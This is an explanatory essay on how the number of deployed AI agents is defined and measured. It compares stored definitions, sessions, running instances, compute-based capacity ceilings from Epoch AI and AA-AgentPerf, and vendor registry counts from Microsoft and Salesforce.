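# Counting AI agents: what the number of deployed agents means and how it is measured

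## What an AI agent consists of, and one day's work counted several ways

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over several steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look things up. Analysts have begun to publish figures for how many agents there are, and the figures differ widely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 products that met its criteria on 31 December 2025. The market research firm IDC put the number of active agents worldwide at 28.6 million for 2025 and expected 79.4 million for 2026, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026). *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents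 at once if all the agents used a cheaper model.

These figures could all be right, because their units differ. A product is something a company offers to users. IDC calls an agent active if it did some useful work on a given day. Li and Bye count sessions that run without a break, and one product can have any number of those.

The meaning of "agent" is also unsettled, because the idea of agency came to AI from several fields, including philosophy, economics and computer science, and newer systems keep stretching it, according to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The underlying working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, compares 18 sources. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, and many, but not all, mention the ability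 to adapt or to change the surroundings, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*.

The programmer Simon Willison's *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* collects many competing definitions of an AI agent. Willison defines one as a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition. OpenAI's definition from October 2025 is looser, a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". A program that drafts one email and stops might meet OpenAI's definition but not Willison's. A textbook definition in the same collection includes worms, thermostats and countries, which makes it too broad to use for counting AI agents.

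Even people who agreed on the loop definition could count agents differently. In May 2026 Boris Mann, whom Willison quotes, called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless and compared it to having 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs. The tab comparison is a good one because someone with 11 tabs open has one browser, perhaps two accounts, and may have opened several hundred tabs since Monday. Agents also have layers that can be counted separately.

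### From the weights to the API caller

The lowest layer of an agent is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Thousands of machines can hold copies of the same weights file, and many agents can run from it, so counting models would give a very small number. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues list rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

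An agent definition is the stored configuration from which an agent starts. It specifies a model, standing instructions, tools and permissions. On Anthropic's hosted service, a developer creates the definition once and refers to it by an ID whenever work begins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Each definition can have several versions, and Anthropic's *Start a session* says that a developer who gives only the ID gets the latest one. If someone edits the instructions at noon, work started that afternoon therefore uses different instructions under the same ID. An inventory for that day would show one agent if it counted IDs and two if it counted versions.

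A definition does nothing until someone deploys it, which means putting it into service in a particular place for particular users. A company might deploy one definition in a customer chat window and again at its internal help desk, with different permissions in each. Some deployments run without a person starting them. Anthropic's service, for example, can launch runs on a schedule. A definition that a company writes but never deploys will still appear in a list of agents the company has built.

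A session is one continuous piece of work, from the opening request to its end or timeout. An instance is one running execution of an agent with its own working context, which is the text available to the model: the request, the steps so far, and any tool results. Vendors do not keep the two terms distinct. Anthropic defines a session as a running agent instance in its overview, but uses the word for the stored conversation history in the guide to its Agent SDK, a kit for programmers who build agents into their own software. Adding up "sessions" across the two products would therefore combine running executions with stored files.

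A single session can contain several instances, because one instance can start others, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. Anthropic built a research tool that works this way, which Willison described in June 2025. A lead agent starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, each with its own context window (the limit on how much text the model can take in at once), and they condense their findings for the lead agent. One question from a user therefore produces one session with four to six instances. The OECD uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents, so the research tool could accurately be counted as one agentic system or as up to six agents.

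The remaining layers concern how an agent appears to other computers. A machine identity is an account or credential that software, not a person, uses to prove its identity. A common example is the service account a program uses to log in to a company's code store. An API caller is the account, key or address from which requests reach a model or a website through an application programming interface (API), the channel programs use to send each other requests. An API key is a secret string sent with each request so that the vendor knows which customer to bill. The number of machine identities or API callers has no fixed relation to the number of instances. Ten thousand instances can share a key, and a single instance can hold one account for email and another for the code store.

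### The life of one instance

Starting an instance on Anthropic's service takes two steps, which the developer can combine in one call. The developer creates a session, which ties a definition to a place where it can run, and then sends a first message. The session has an ID as soon as it is created, but it does no work until that message is sent.

The model then receives the context and returns either text or a request to use a tool. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop may run for a minute or for hours.

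The loop eventually stops, either because the work seems finished or because a person has to approve something. Anthropic's *Session operations* lists such a session as "idle", and Alibaba Cloud's *Manage Sessions* has the same status with much the same triggers. A new message sets the session running again. Anthropic warns that a session can be idle while a larger workflow is still open. Anyone counting the agents that exist at noon therefore has to decide whether to include idle ones. They hardly matter when measuring the load on hardware, but they probably belong in a count of agents that might act that afternoon.

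Pauses also make it harder to tell when one instance has ended and another has begun. With the Agent SDK, a programmer can shut down the process, move the history file to a different machine and continue the conversation there in a new process with the full context. Most people would call this the same agent, though a log would list two processes.

Forking an instance creates a second one by copying the first one's state, so both continue from the same past. In the Agent SDK, the copy gets its own session ID, the original's ID and history stay unchanged, and the programmer can resume either one separately. A 2025 proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting code editors to agents, also makes the fork a new session with its own ID. Programmers fork to try a different approach while keeping the option to go back. However, the fork copies only the conversation, so if both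 instances work in the same folder, each one's edits change the actual files and are visible to the other. Two session IDs may therefore belong to agents that share a past and a folder, which a list of IDs alone doesn't show.

When a session is over, someone may archive it, delete it or leave it in place. On Alibaba's service, archiving or deleting it changes its status to "terminated". Anthropic keeps the transcripts of its hosted sessions until the customer deletes them, so records of finished sessions accumulate. Deleting a session doesn't change the model's weights or the agent's definition, and the next task starts a new instance from the same definition.

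### Forty bug reports

An invented firm has one agent definition, for an agent that fixes software bugs. The firm has three deployments of the agent, one each on the code for its web shop, phone app and billing system. In one day the three deployments receive a total of 40 bug reports. Each report starts one main instance, which reads the report and starts five sub-agents to search the code and reproduce the fault. In two cases an engineer dislikes the proposed repair and forks the main instance once to try another. The forks already contain what the sub-agents found, so they start none of their own. Every instance logs in to the code store under the same service account. Requests to the model carry one of two API keys, one for the billing system and one for everything else, because the accountants want separate bills.

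The number of instances started is 242: 40 main instances, 200 sub-agents (40 × 5) and 2 forks. An instance that pauses and resumes counts once.

| Unit | Count for the day | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definitions | 1 | the stored configuration |
| Deployments | 3 | web shop, phone app, billing system |
| Sessions | 40 (42 if forks count) | one for each bug report, plus the two forks |
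| Instances started | 242 | 40 main instances, 200 sub-agents, 2 forks |
| Machine identities | 1 | the shared service account |
| API keys | 2 | one for billing, one for the rest |

Every row describes the same day's repairs. The firm could tell its investors that it has 242 agents at work and tell an auditor that it has one, and each number would be correct for the unit being counted.

Some of the counts also change for reasons that have little to do with how much work gets done. In the account that Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers mention early versions of their research tool that started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. If the firm's agent had that fault and started 50 sub-agents for each of the 40 bug reports, the count would be 40 + 2,000 + 2 = 2,042 instances. If the firm instead rewrote its agent so that the main instance did all the searching itself, the count would fall to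 42. Three teams that each saved their own copy of the configuration would turn one definition into three, and an administrator who issued a separate credential to every instance would turn one identity into 242. The number of sessions is steadier than the other counts because it follows the number of bug reports, but an engineer who reopened an old session for each new bug, to keep the context, could do a week's work in one session.

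### Stock, flow and Little's law

A stock is the number of things that exist at a moment, and a flow is the number that start or finish in a period. The firm's one definition and three deployments are stocks, because they still exist at three in the morning when no bug reports are coming in. The 242 instances are a flow, so the count has to be given with its period, one day. At the same pace, the firm starts 1,694 instances in a week and about 88,000 in a year without growing.

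The stock of instances running at any one moment is far smaller. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved for queues in 1961, connects it to the flow:

average number running = starts per unit of time × average duration

Textbooks write this as L = λW. Suppose each of the firm's instances runs for 12 minutes. The firm starts 242 instances a day, and a day has 1,440 minutes, so it starts about 0.168 instances per minute. Multiplying that rate by 12 minutes gives an average of about 2.02 instances running at once.

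The law follows from adding up the same running time in two ways. The 242 instances run for a total of 242 × 12 = 2,904 instance-minutes. Counting the running instances every minute and adding up the counts at midnight would give the same total, apart from a small difference due to instances that run across midnight. Dividing this total by the 1,440 minutes in a day again gives an average of 2.02 running instances. The law holds even if instances start at irregular times and vary in length, provided that the period is much longer than a typical run and the number of running instances doesn't steadily grow.

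A day can average two running instances even if two are hardly ever running. If we ignore the forks and assume that the bug reports arrive one after another and each main instance runs alongside its five sub-agents, then six instances run for eight hours and none run for the other sixteen. The average is still two, but the firm needs enough capacity for six.

The average number of agents running depends on how long each run lasts as well as how many runs start, so it can rise because the agents are doing more work or because they are working more slowly. If faster chips cut each run from 12 minutes to 6, the average would drop to about one, although the firm would fix just as many bugs. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* advertises sessions that operate for hours. If the firm's instances ran for two hours each, about 20 would be running on average.

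The law can also convert one published figure into another. Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session. Such an agent runs for all 1,440 minutes of the day, as long as 120 of the firm's 12-minute instances combined, so the firm's 242 instances equal about two agents by their definition.

"Duration" can also mean several things. Suppose the engineers take a while to look at each repair, so a session stays open for eight hours on average. Counting the forks, 42 sessions a day × one third of a day gives 14 sessions open at once, most of them idle. If the firm keeps each transcript for 30 days, it has about 42 × 30 = 1,260 sessions on file. The firm therefore has two instances running, 14 sessions open and 1,260 stored. All three figures are stocks, and a vendor's dashboard could plausibly label any of them "agents".

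### Where the views divide

People who had the firm's logs would agree on what happened that day but could still disagree about which figure to call the number of agents. Much of that disagreement is about whether an agent exists while nothing is running. People who think it doesn't will count concurrent instances and use the supply of chips to set an upper limit. Those who think an idle agent still exists will count definitions or deployments, and must then decide whether to include one that nobody has used for months. Measures of daily activity exist largely to exclude such agents, but they require a decision about what qualifies as activity.

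Someone responsible for security may care most about who can log in to what, and for that purpose the firm has one agent, or at least one account to watch. One could also argue that "how many agents?" has no answer until the person asking explains what the number is for.

Other disagreements remain whichever unit one prefers. It is unclear whether anyone outside the firm could check the figure of 242, because the model's vendor sees two keys and the code store records one busy account. It is also unclear whether 200 sub-agents with the same weights and instructions count as 200 workers or as something closer to one fast worker. A legislator who wanted to impose duties on firms with more than 100 agents would have to pick a unit knowing that this firm could rewrite its software to go from 242 agents to 42 and still fix the same 40 bugs.

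## The view that agents are what is running now: concurrent instances and computing capacity

People who think only running agents should count start from the fact that a firm can't run more instances at once than the chips behind its model can serve, however it writes its software. A stored definition sends no emails and edits no code until a machine runs it, and running it takes memory and processing time on expensive hardware. Chips are also easier for outsiders to count than software, because a handful of companies make most of them and report their sales.

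Counting only running agents also gives vendors no reason to pad a list with agents that nobody uses. Government statistics don't include a competing count. In its call for an "agentic census", the MIT Media Lab pointed out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring AI agents' capabilities or economic effect.

### Dividing the hardware by the agent

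Estimates of this kind all rest on one division:

agents that could run at once = available computing capacity ÷ capacity one agent needs

Forecasters used this way of counting before there were many agents to count, mostly to estimate how many copies of a human-level AI could run once someone had built one. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4, assuming that the chips that trained the model could afterwards run it. He estimated that training took about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers it learns in training) to produce a token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. With an assumed 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, GPT-4 would need 10¹² operations per token, so the chips could produce about 3 million tokens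 per second. Davidson assumed that each copy would produce 10 tokens per second, roughly a human pace, which gave 300,000 copies.

The count depends heavily on the allowance of 10 tokens per second, which is a choice. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. The same output would take 50 million copies at human speed, and neither count is more correct.

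Davidson's version is also limited to the chips that trained one model, which suits a question about one company but not one about the world. It measures the computing an agent needs only in arithmetic operations, although chips that run language models spend much of their time moving data.

### Why one rack can serve hundreds of users

The second limit determines how many agents fit on a chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

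To produce one token, the rack reads the model's weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, these reads take about 0.87 seconds. But one read can serve every user in the batch, the group whose requests the rack handles together. Each additional user adds only about half a millisecond to the whole reply, for reading that user's cache. The cache holds intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process earlier text again. A reply for one user therefore takes about 0.87 seconds, and replies for 100 users together take about 0.92 seconds.

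The savings end at about 870 users if each request has 8,000 tokens of input. Past that point, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, so doubling the number of users doubles the time. The savings end at about 130 users if each request has 25,000 tokens of input. This limit particularly affects agents, because every tool result lengthens the context.

Real racks also do worse than this theory. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of a closely related model, the estimated output of a GB200 rack with short requests fell from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Epoch AI then scaled up to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that it estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It required a speed of at least 35 tokens per second for each user. Dividing its totals by 35 gives a rough number of sessions that could all be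 producing text at that speed:

| Input and output per request | Estimated output, all 3.4 million GPUs | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second | about 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second | about 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second | about 14 million |

The chips, model and minimum speed are the same in every row, but the number of sessions varies by a factor of 40 depending on how much text each session keeps in context. An estimate of how many agents the world's chips can run could be off by more than an order of magnitude if it leaves out context length.

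### Epoch AI's estimate for chips made through 2027

The largest recent application of the division is Li and Bye's October 2026 estimate. Most of the hardware it covers did not exist when the 2025 figures ended. Li and Bye start with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which they treat as the bottleneck in making AI chips. This fast, expensive memory sits beside the processor and holds both the weights and the caches.

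Li and Bye use projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GPUs manufacturers could produce. They express the total in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300 because chips differ in how much they can do. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of this memory, according to Epoch AI, or about 288 gigabytes per GPU, so a million gigabytes would be enough for roughly 3,500 GPUs.

The next step is to multiply the number of GPUs by the number of agents each can run at once, which depends heavily on the model. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models, or 1.9 billion on the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The range for top models as a group is about 30 to 170 million. Switching from Fable 5 to DeepSeek therefore multiplies the count by 32 to 63. The estimate for Fable 5 is probably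 a range partly because outsiders know little about how closed models are built.

These are forecasts of what the hardware could support, and their starting figures are a weak point. The work behind the memory bottleneck relies on chip volumes that Epoch AI infers from revenue. Companies report revenue for a whole business segment, so Epoch AI divides it by an estimated average price per chip and gives its results with 90% confidence intervals. For other suppliers it uses whatever data is available, such as Amazon's own disclosure for its Trainium2 chips and analysts' figures for Huawei. Li and Bye also warn that slow construction of data centres could delay when the chips start running agents.

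Finally, Li and Bye convert the number of agents into an equivalent number of full-time workers. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. Multiplying 1.9 billion agents by 4.2 gives 7.98 billion, which they round to 8 billion full-time workers. For the top models, they get about 140 million to 700 million. They cite an estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

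The factor of 4.2 compares only hours, as Li and Bye note. They add that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of the work varies. The factor also depends on agents having work around the clock. Some work, such as checking a large body of code, can be left for the night. But if customers mostly want answers while they are at their desks, many of the agents will sit unused for the other 128 hours of the week, and the factor will shrink towards one. Either way, there would have to be enough chips for the busy hours.

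*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate of 6.8 million AI workers. It estimates that they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people, but would be no faster than people at work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop software. The same chips could therefore be reported as equivalent to 6.8 million workers or 680 million, depending on how computing capacity is converted to workers.

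### How AA-AgentPerf measures agents per megawatt

The weakest input in all these calculations is the computing capacity that one agent needs. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, designed the AA-AgentPerf benchmark to measure it directly. The launch announcement, *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), describes adding simulated agents to a real system until the service becomes too slow.

The simulated agents replay sessions that Artificial Analysis recorded while three open models fixed issues in public code repositories, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Sessions run for up to 200 turns. *AA-AgentPerf* reports that each request carries between about 5,000 and 131,000 tokens of input, with a mean of about 27,000. The median reply is only about 150 tokens, so an agent mostly reads a lot and then issues a short command. The replay also includes pauses for tool use, with lengths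 drawn from real durations.

The launch version set three levels of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with a minimum speed and a limit on the wait for the first token:

| Service level | Minimum speed per agent | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| Tier 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| Tier 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

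A system passes if at least three quarters of requests reach the minimum speed and at least 95% start within the time limit. To find the maximum number of agents, the testers double the number until the system misses a target, then keep halving the gap between the highest number that passed and the lowest that failed. If a system passed with 1,024 agents and failed with 2,048, they would try 1,536 next.

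Artificial Analysis then divides the maximum by the measured power draw to get agents per megawatt, which is useful when electricity limits how much hardware a company can run. However, the measurement covers only the GPUs and their memory. It excludes the CPUs, network and cooling, so multiplying agents per megawatt by a data centre's total power would overestimate the number of agents.

Running more agents on a system raises total output but slows each agent, so a system that must deliver 180 tokens per second to each agent can serve far fewer agents than one that must deliver only 20. If an advertisement bases its agent count on the lower speed, a customer who requires the higher speed would need several times as many chips to run that many agents.

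The results also depend on the serving software, which groups requests into batches, selects which caches to keep and spreads the work across chips. Artificial Analysis found that different configurations of this software changed the results significantly, and that configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro were improving almost daily. Nvidia submitted its own tuned configurations for the B300 and GB300, while Artificial Analysis built the ones for Nvidia's older H200 and AMD's MI355X. Artificial Analysis says the H200 and MI355X configurations may have more room to improve. Some of the measured lead of Nvidia's newer chips could therefore come from tuning.

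The announcement reports a large jump in the number of agents from Nvidia's Hopper generation to its Blackwell generation, and an advantage for full racks over smaller systems. Nvidia, which sells the hardware, advertises agentic coding performance up to 20 times better than in previous generations. Even a much smaller gain would quickly make an estimate of agents per GPU out of date.

At launch, Artificial Analysis reported the maximum number of agents per megawatt as its main result. It now leads with a curve that plots the total number of tokens a system processes per second against the speed of each request. A reader who wants a number of agents can still pick a speed and calculate the number from the curve. I think the curve is the better way to present the data, since the count was always a single point on it.

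### What the chips are actually doing

None of these figures is a full count of running agents. A capacity estimate gives the number of agents the hardware could run at once, but companies also use that hardware to train new models, run experiments, answer ordinary chat questions and generate images. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers' models.

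Li and Bye make a similar allowance when they estimate revenue from their agents. They assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, and call this conservative. Applying the same 20% to the number of agents would cut the range for top models from 30–170 million to 6–34 million. Even at 20%, the implied revenue at current prices is $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, much of the capacity will go unsold.

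A weakness of the revenue comparison is that it assumes current prices. Stewart reports that the price of any given level of performance has fallen by about 47% each quarter for three years, or roughly 13-fold per year. If prices keep falling at that rate, the same agents would bring in far less money, and the revenue gap would be little evidence of whether anyone was using them. Stewart leaves the question of demand open, as do Li and Bye.

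Present-day use is also hard to estimate. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared its supply estimate of 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second with an estimate of demand. Assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensely as reports described at Meta and Apple, it estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Together, the two ranges put demand anywhere from 1% of what the chips could produce to eight times as much as they could produce.

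Companies record actual use, but they record it in tokens. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Most of the agents' tokens came from processing the same text again.

Dividing those tokens by the number of tokens per session gives a shaky estimate of the number of sessions. The sample that Artificial Analysis gives to hardware makers contains 500 sessions and 18,997 requests, or about 38 requests per session. At 27,000 tokens per request, a session processes about a million tokens. If OpenRouter's agents worked the same way, 7.3 trillion tokens would be about 7 million sessions. If they used half as much context, it would be about 14 million. Estimating how many sessions ran at once would also require knowing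 the period that the tokens cover and how long the average session lasts.

### Agents that wait, and agents that all start at once

This view also makes it hard to count agents that are in the middle of a task but not using a GPU. Agents are often in this state because they have to wait for their tools. The median tool call takes about one second. The benchmark's median reply of 150 tokens takes 7.5 seconds to write at 20 tokens per second but only about 0.8 seconds at 180, so a fast agent can spend more time waiting for its tools than writing.

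An agent still exists during the second it spends searching a folder, and Artificial Analysis treats such agents as active throughout. But the longest pause in its test is five seconds. A real agent may wait twenty minutes for a large program's test results, or all night for a person to approve a payment.

How much hardware a waiting agent uses depends on where the operator stores its cache. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, so one for 27,000 tokens would take up a little under a gigabyte. If the operator keeps the cache in the GPU's memory, the agent still occupies scarce hardware. If the operator moves it to cheaper memory, the agent occupies almost none, but it will still carry on with the payment as soon as someone approves it. Someone who defines agents by the hardware they use would have to leave this second agent out, which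 seems wrong if the count is meant to show what might act tomorrow.

One reply is to count an instance as running from its first request until it finishes, including pauses. This fits ordinary usage better, but it loses much of the view's appeal. Chips no longer limit the count, because an operator can store a very large number of waiting sessions on ordinary disks. An outsider would also need the operator's records to count them.

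An average count can also hide how much capacity agents need at their peak. The bug-fixing firm had two instances running on average but needed capacity for six, because each main instance started five sub-agents. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm with a rival benchmark called AgentX, lists such bursts of sub-agents among the features that distinguish real agent traffic from the single questions in older tests. AA-AgentPerf keeps every simulated agent active for the whole test phase, so its maximum applies to a steady load. An operator who expects bursts has to leave some capacity free, and would run fewer agents on average than that maximum.

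There are therefore at least two valid counts of running agents, the average over a day and the peak. A company planning its electricity supply needs the peak. The average is better for comparing agents with a workforce, since it reflects the hours the agents ran.

### A moving ceiling

The capacity for running agents is growing faster than raw computing power. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agentic inference capacity, the ability of the world's chips to serve agents, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Each unit of computing power could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as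 a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

This does not imply 4.6 times as many agents. If users moved to a model that needed five times as much hardware per agent, the maximum number of agents would fall slightly despite the growth. Users might also keep the same number of agents and have them think for longer.

Defenders of the view can accept nearly all of this and still find the capacity figure useful as a ceiling. Suppose someone predicts that a billion agents will be running at once on Claude Fable 5 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 30 to 60 million, which shows, without any survey of companies, that the prediction is at least 16 times too high.

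The ceiling can also show that a claim is possible. IDC's figure for 2025 is 28.6 million daily active agents. If each ran for 12 minutes a day, Little's law gives an average of about 240,000 running at once. That is far below the 14 million sessions that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could have supported at the end of that year, even with very long contexts. IDC's figure is therefore compatible with the available hardware, but this doesn't show that it is correct.

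Stewart describes nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound, but this is only the highest figure among the five models in Epoch AI's comparison, and a smaller model than DeepSeek V4 Pro would allow more. The estimate starts from memory shipments in 2025 through 2027, so it leaves out older chips that still work. It also excludes laptops and phones, which can run small models without high-bandwidth memory. An upper bound is fairly reliable for agents running a named model at a stated speed and context length, but an upper bound for all agents would require deciding how weak a model can be before its sessions stop counting.

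For some questions, the maximum number of agents that could run matters more than the number running now. If thieves stole a model's weights, or a company devoted all its hardware to one project, the useful figure would be how many copies the available chips could run, and how quickly.

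## The view that agents are what has been built and deployed: vendor and company inventories

Someone responsible for what a company's agents do needs a list that includes agents that aren't running. People who count built agents therefore treat the stored definition as the agent and each run as something the agent does.

The main argument for this view is that a definition lasts long enough for someone to be responsible for it. A definition may stay in place for months, and a company can record its name, owner, the data it can reach and whether anyone approved it, while an instance may be over in 12 minutes, before anyone could review it. Microsoft, which sells a registry of agents called Agent 365, argues that a security team without a central list can't tell which agents are active, who created them or what data they use.

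A company can also block a definition to prevent later runs, which stopping a single faulty instance would not do. Microsoft lets administrators do this from the registry, where they can also delete an agent or give it a new owner. An agent needs a new owner if, for example, the analyst who built it to read sales contracts leaves the company, because it may keep reading contracts with nobody responsible for it.

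When it announced Agent 365 in November 2025, Microsoft advised companies to "manage agents the way you manage people". Like a staff list, a list of agent definitions includes those that aren't working at the moment. But the number of definitions, unlike the number of staff, doesn't give a rough idea of how much work a company can do in a day, because the company can run one definition a thousand times at once or never run it.

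### "Created", "appeared" and "registered"

Vendors publish most of the large counts of built agents, and what those counts include depends largely on the verb the vendor chooses. OpenAI said in January 2024 that users had created over 3 million custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Because the verb is "created", the count includes quick experiments that were never opened again. Many custom GPTs had instructions but no tools to call in a loop, so they wouldn't be agents by Willison's definition.

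Microsoft also said in July 2025 that customers had "created 3 million agents" that year with SharePoint, its document-sharing service, and Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025*. That figure is a flow, since it covers one year's creations. It leaves out agents built with other tools and doesn't show how many of the 3 million were still in use.

The counts became much larger once Microsoft had a registry. In March 2026, after two months of trials with customers, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* announced that "tens of millions of agents have appeared in the Agent 365 Registry". On its earnings call of 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported "nearly 40 million agents registered across tens of thousands of companies". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) reports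 that Nadella told investors on 28 October that "over 50 million agents are now in the registry", up more than 30% in a quarter.

"Appeared" is probably the most accurate of these verbs. "Registered" suggests that someone chose to enter each agent, but the registry automatically collects details from the platforms it supports, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). A customer can also connect another company's platform, such as Salesforce's or Amazon's, and Agent 365 then copies that platform's agents into the registry. If a firm connected a platform with 800 existing agents, the registry would grow by 800 that day without anyone building a new one.

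Duprey takes the 50 million as a sign of how fast companies are putting AI to work, but some of the growth could equally come from new customers and newly connected platforms. In November, Microsoft (2026) wrote that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents "since its May 2026 launch", but the registry already held tens of millions in March. Unless Microsoft emptied it in between, a large part of the total predates the launch.

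Copying agents between platforms also means that the vendors' counts can't be added together. If a sales team builds an agent on Salesforce's platform and its employer connects that platform to Microsoft's, the agent could be in both companies' figures.

### What is on Microsoft's list

Microsoft's guide for administrators describes the registry figure on their dashboard as the total of all agents available in the organisation's catalogue, including those built by Microsoft and its partners as well as the organisation's own. The figure can therefore include an agent that Microsoft supplied and no employee has opened. If the 50 million is the sum of these dashboard totals, a standard Microsoft agent such as Researcher counts once for every customer that has it.

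That kind of repetition can't explain most of the total, though. Forty million agents across tens of thousands of companies is an average of between 400 and 2,000 per company, so twenty standard agents in each catalogue would make up at most 5% of the total.

The variety of things on the list matters more. Microsoft defines an agent as something that performs tasks "autonomously or semi-autonomously" using instructions, knowledge and tools. Its categories include SharePoint agents, which typically draw on an organisation's stored documents, and business-process agents, which are automated sequences of tasks and decisions. A helper that finds the holiday policy in a folder counts as one agent, and so does a system that writes and tests software for hours. Administrators can see drafts from Copilot Studio but not from Microsoft's other building tools, so whether an unfinished agent is counted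 may depend on where it was made.

Microsoft's term "agent instance" can also mislead someone looking for the number of runs. Its guide uses the term for an agent that has its own identity and that a developer has extended with the Agent 365 software kit. Such an instance is an entry on the list and may run many times.

The same dashboard reports use separately. It shows how many people sent a prompt to at least one agent in the last 30 days, and it shows agent run-time, the total hours from the start of each request to its completion. Dividing 30 days of run-time by 720, the number of hours in that period, gives the average number of requests in progress at once. An organisation with 5,000 listed agents and 7,200 hours of run-time would have averaged ten requests in progress.

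The number of listed agents and the amount of agent activity can grow at very different rates. In the quarter when the registry grew by about 30%, the total number of agent activities that customers had audited with Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, grew fivefold to 7.6 billion, according to Duprey. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since the total would also rise if more customers had turned on auditing.

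### Salesforce and "activated"

Salesforce, which sells business software and the agent-building platform Agentforce, counts activated agents, which is a stricter measure. Its August 2026 analysis found that the average number of "agents activated per organization increased nearly 3x" (Salesforce, 2026). An activated agent is one that someone has put into service, so the count leaves out drafts but can still include agents that receive no work.

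The averages behind this rose from 5 agents in February 2025 to 13 in April 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce*. That is a 2.6-fold increase, or about 7% a month. Salesforce describes the period as "the past year" in one place, but Newsbytes.PH's *Salesforce says enterprise AI agent deployments nearly tripled* (2026) gives the period as 14 months, which fits the dates. At 7% a month, the increase over twelve months would be only 2.25-fold.

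The sample probably affects the result more than the choice of months does. Salesforce included only businesses that had activated agents in production in every month of the period. This excludes firms that tried agents and gave up, and firms that started in, say, June 2025. The analysis therefore describes early customers who stayed, and the average for all customers could be growing faster or slower. Readers also can't calculate a total number of agents without knowing how many businesses were in the sample.

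During 2025, the average agent went from having two skills to having six. A skill is something like looking up a record or answering a customer's question. Five agents with two skills each make 10 combinations of agent and skill, and 13 agents with six skills each make 78, so by this rough measure the firms' total grew almost eightfold. A firm that put each new skill in a separate agent would have reported much faster growth in agents for the same abilities.

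Salesforce seems to recognise that the number of agents is a poor measure of work, because it also publishes a count of Agentic Work Units, the discrete tasks that agents complete. It reported 734 million units as of April 2026, though its wording leaves unclear whether this is a monthly figure or a running total. Retail businesses' output rose 18-fold over 14 months, while the average number of agents per business across all industries rose 2.6-fold. Unless retailers added agents far faster than other businesses, most of the growth in their output must have come from using agents more heavily.

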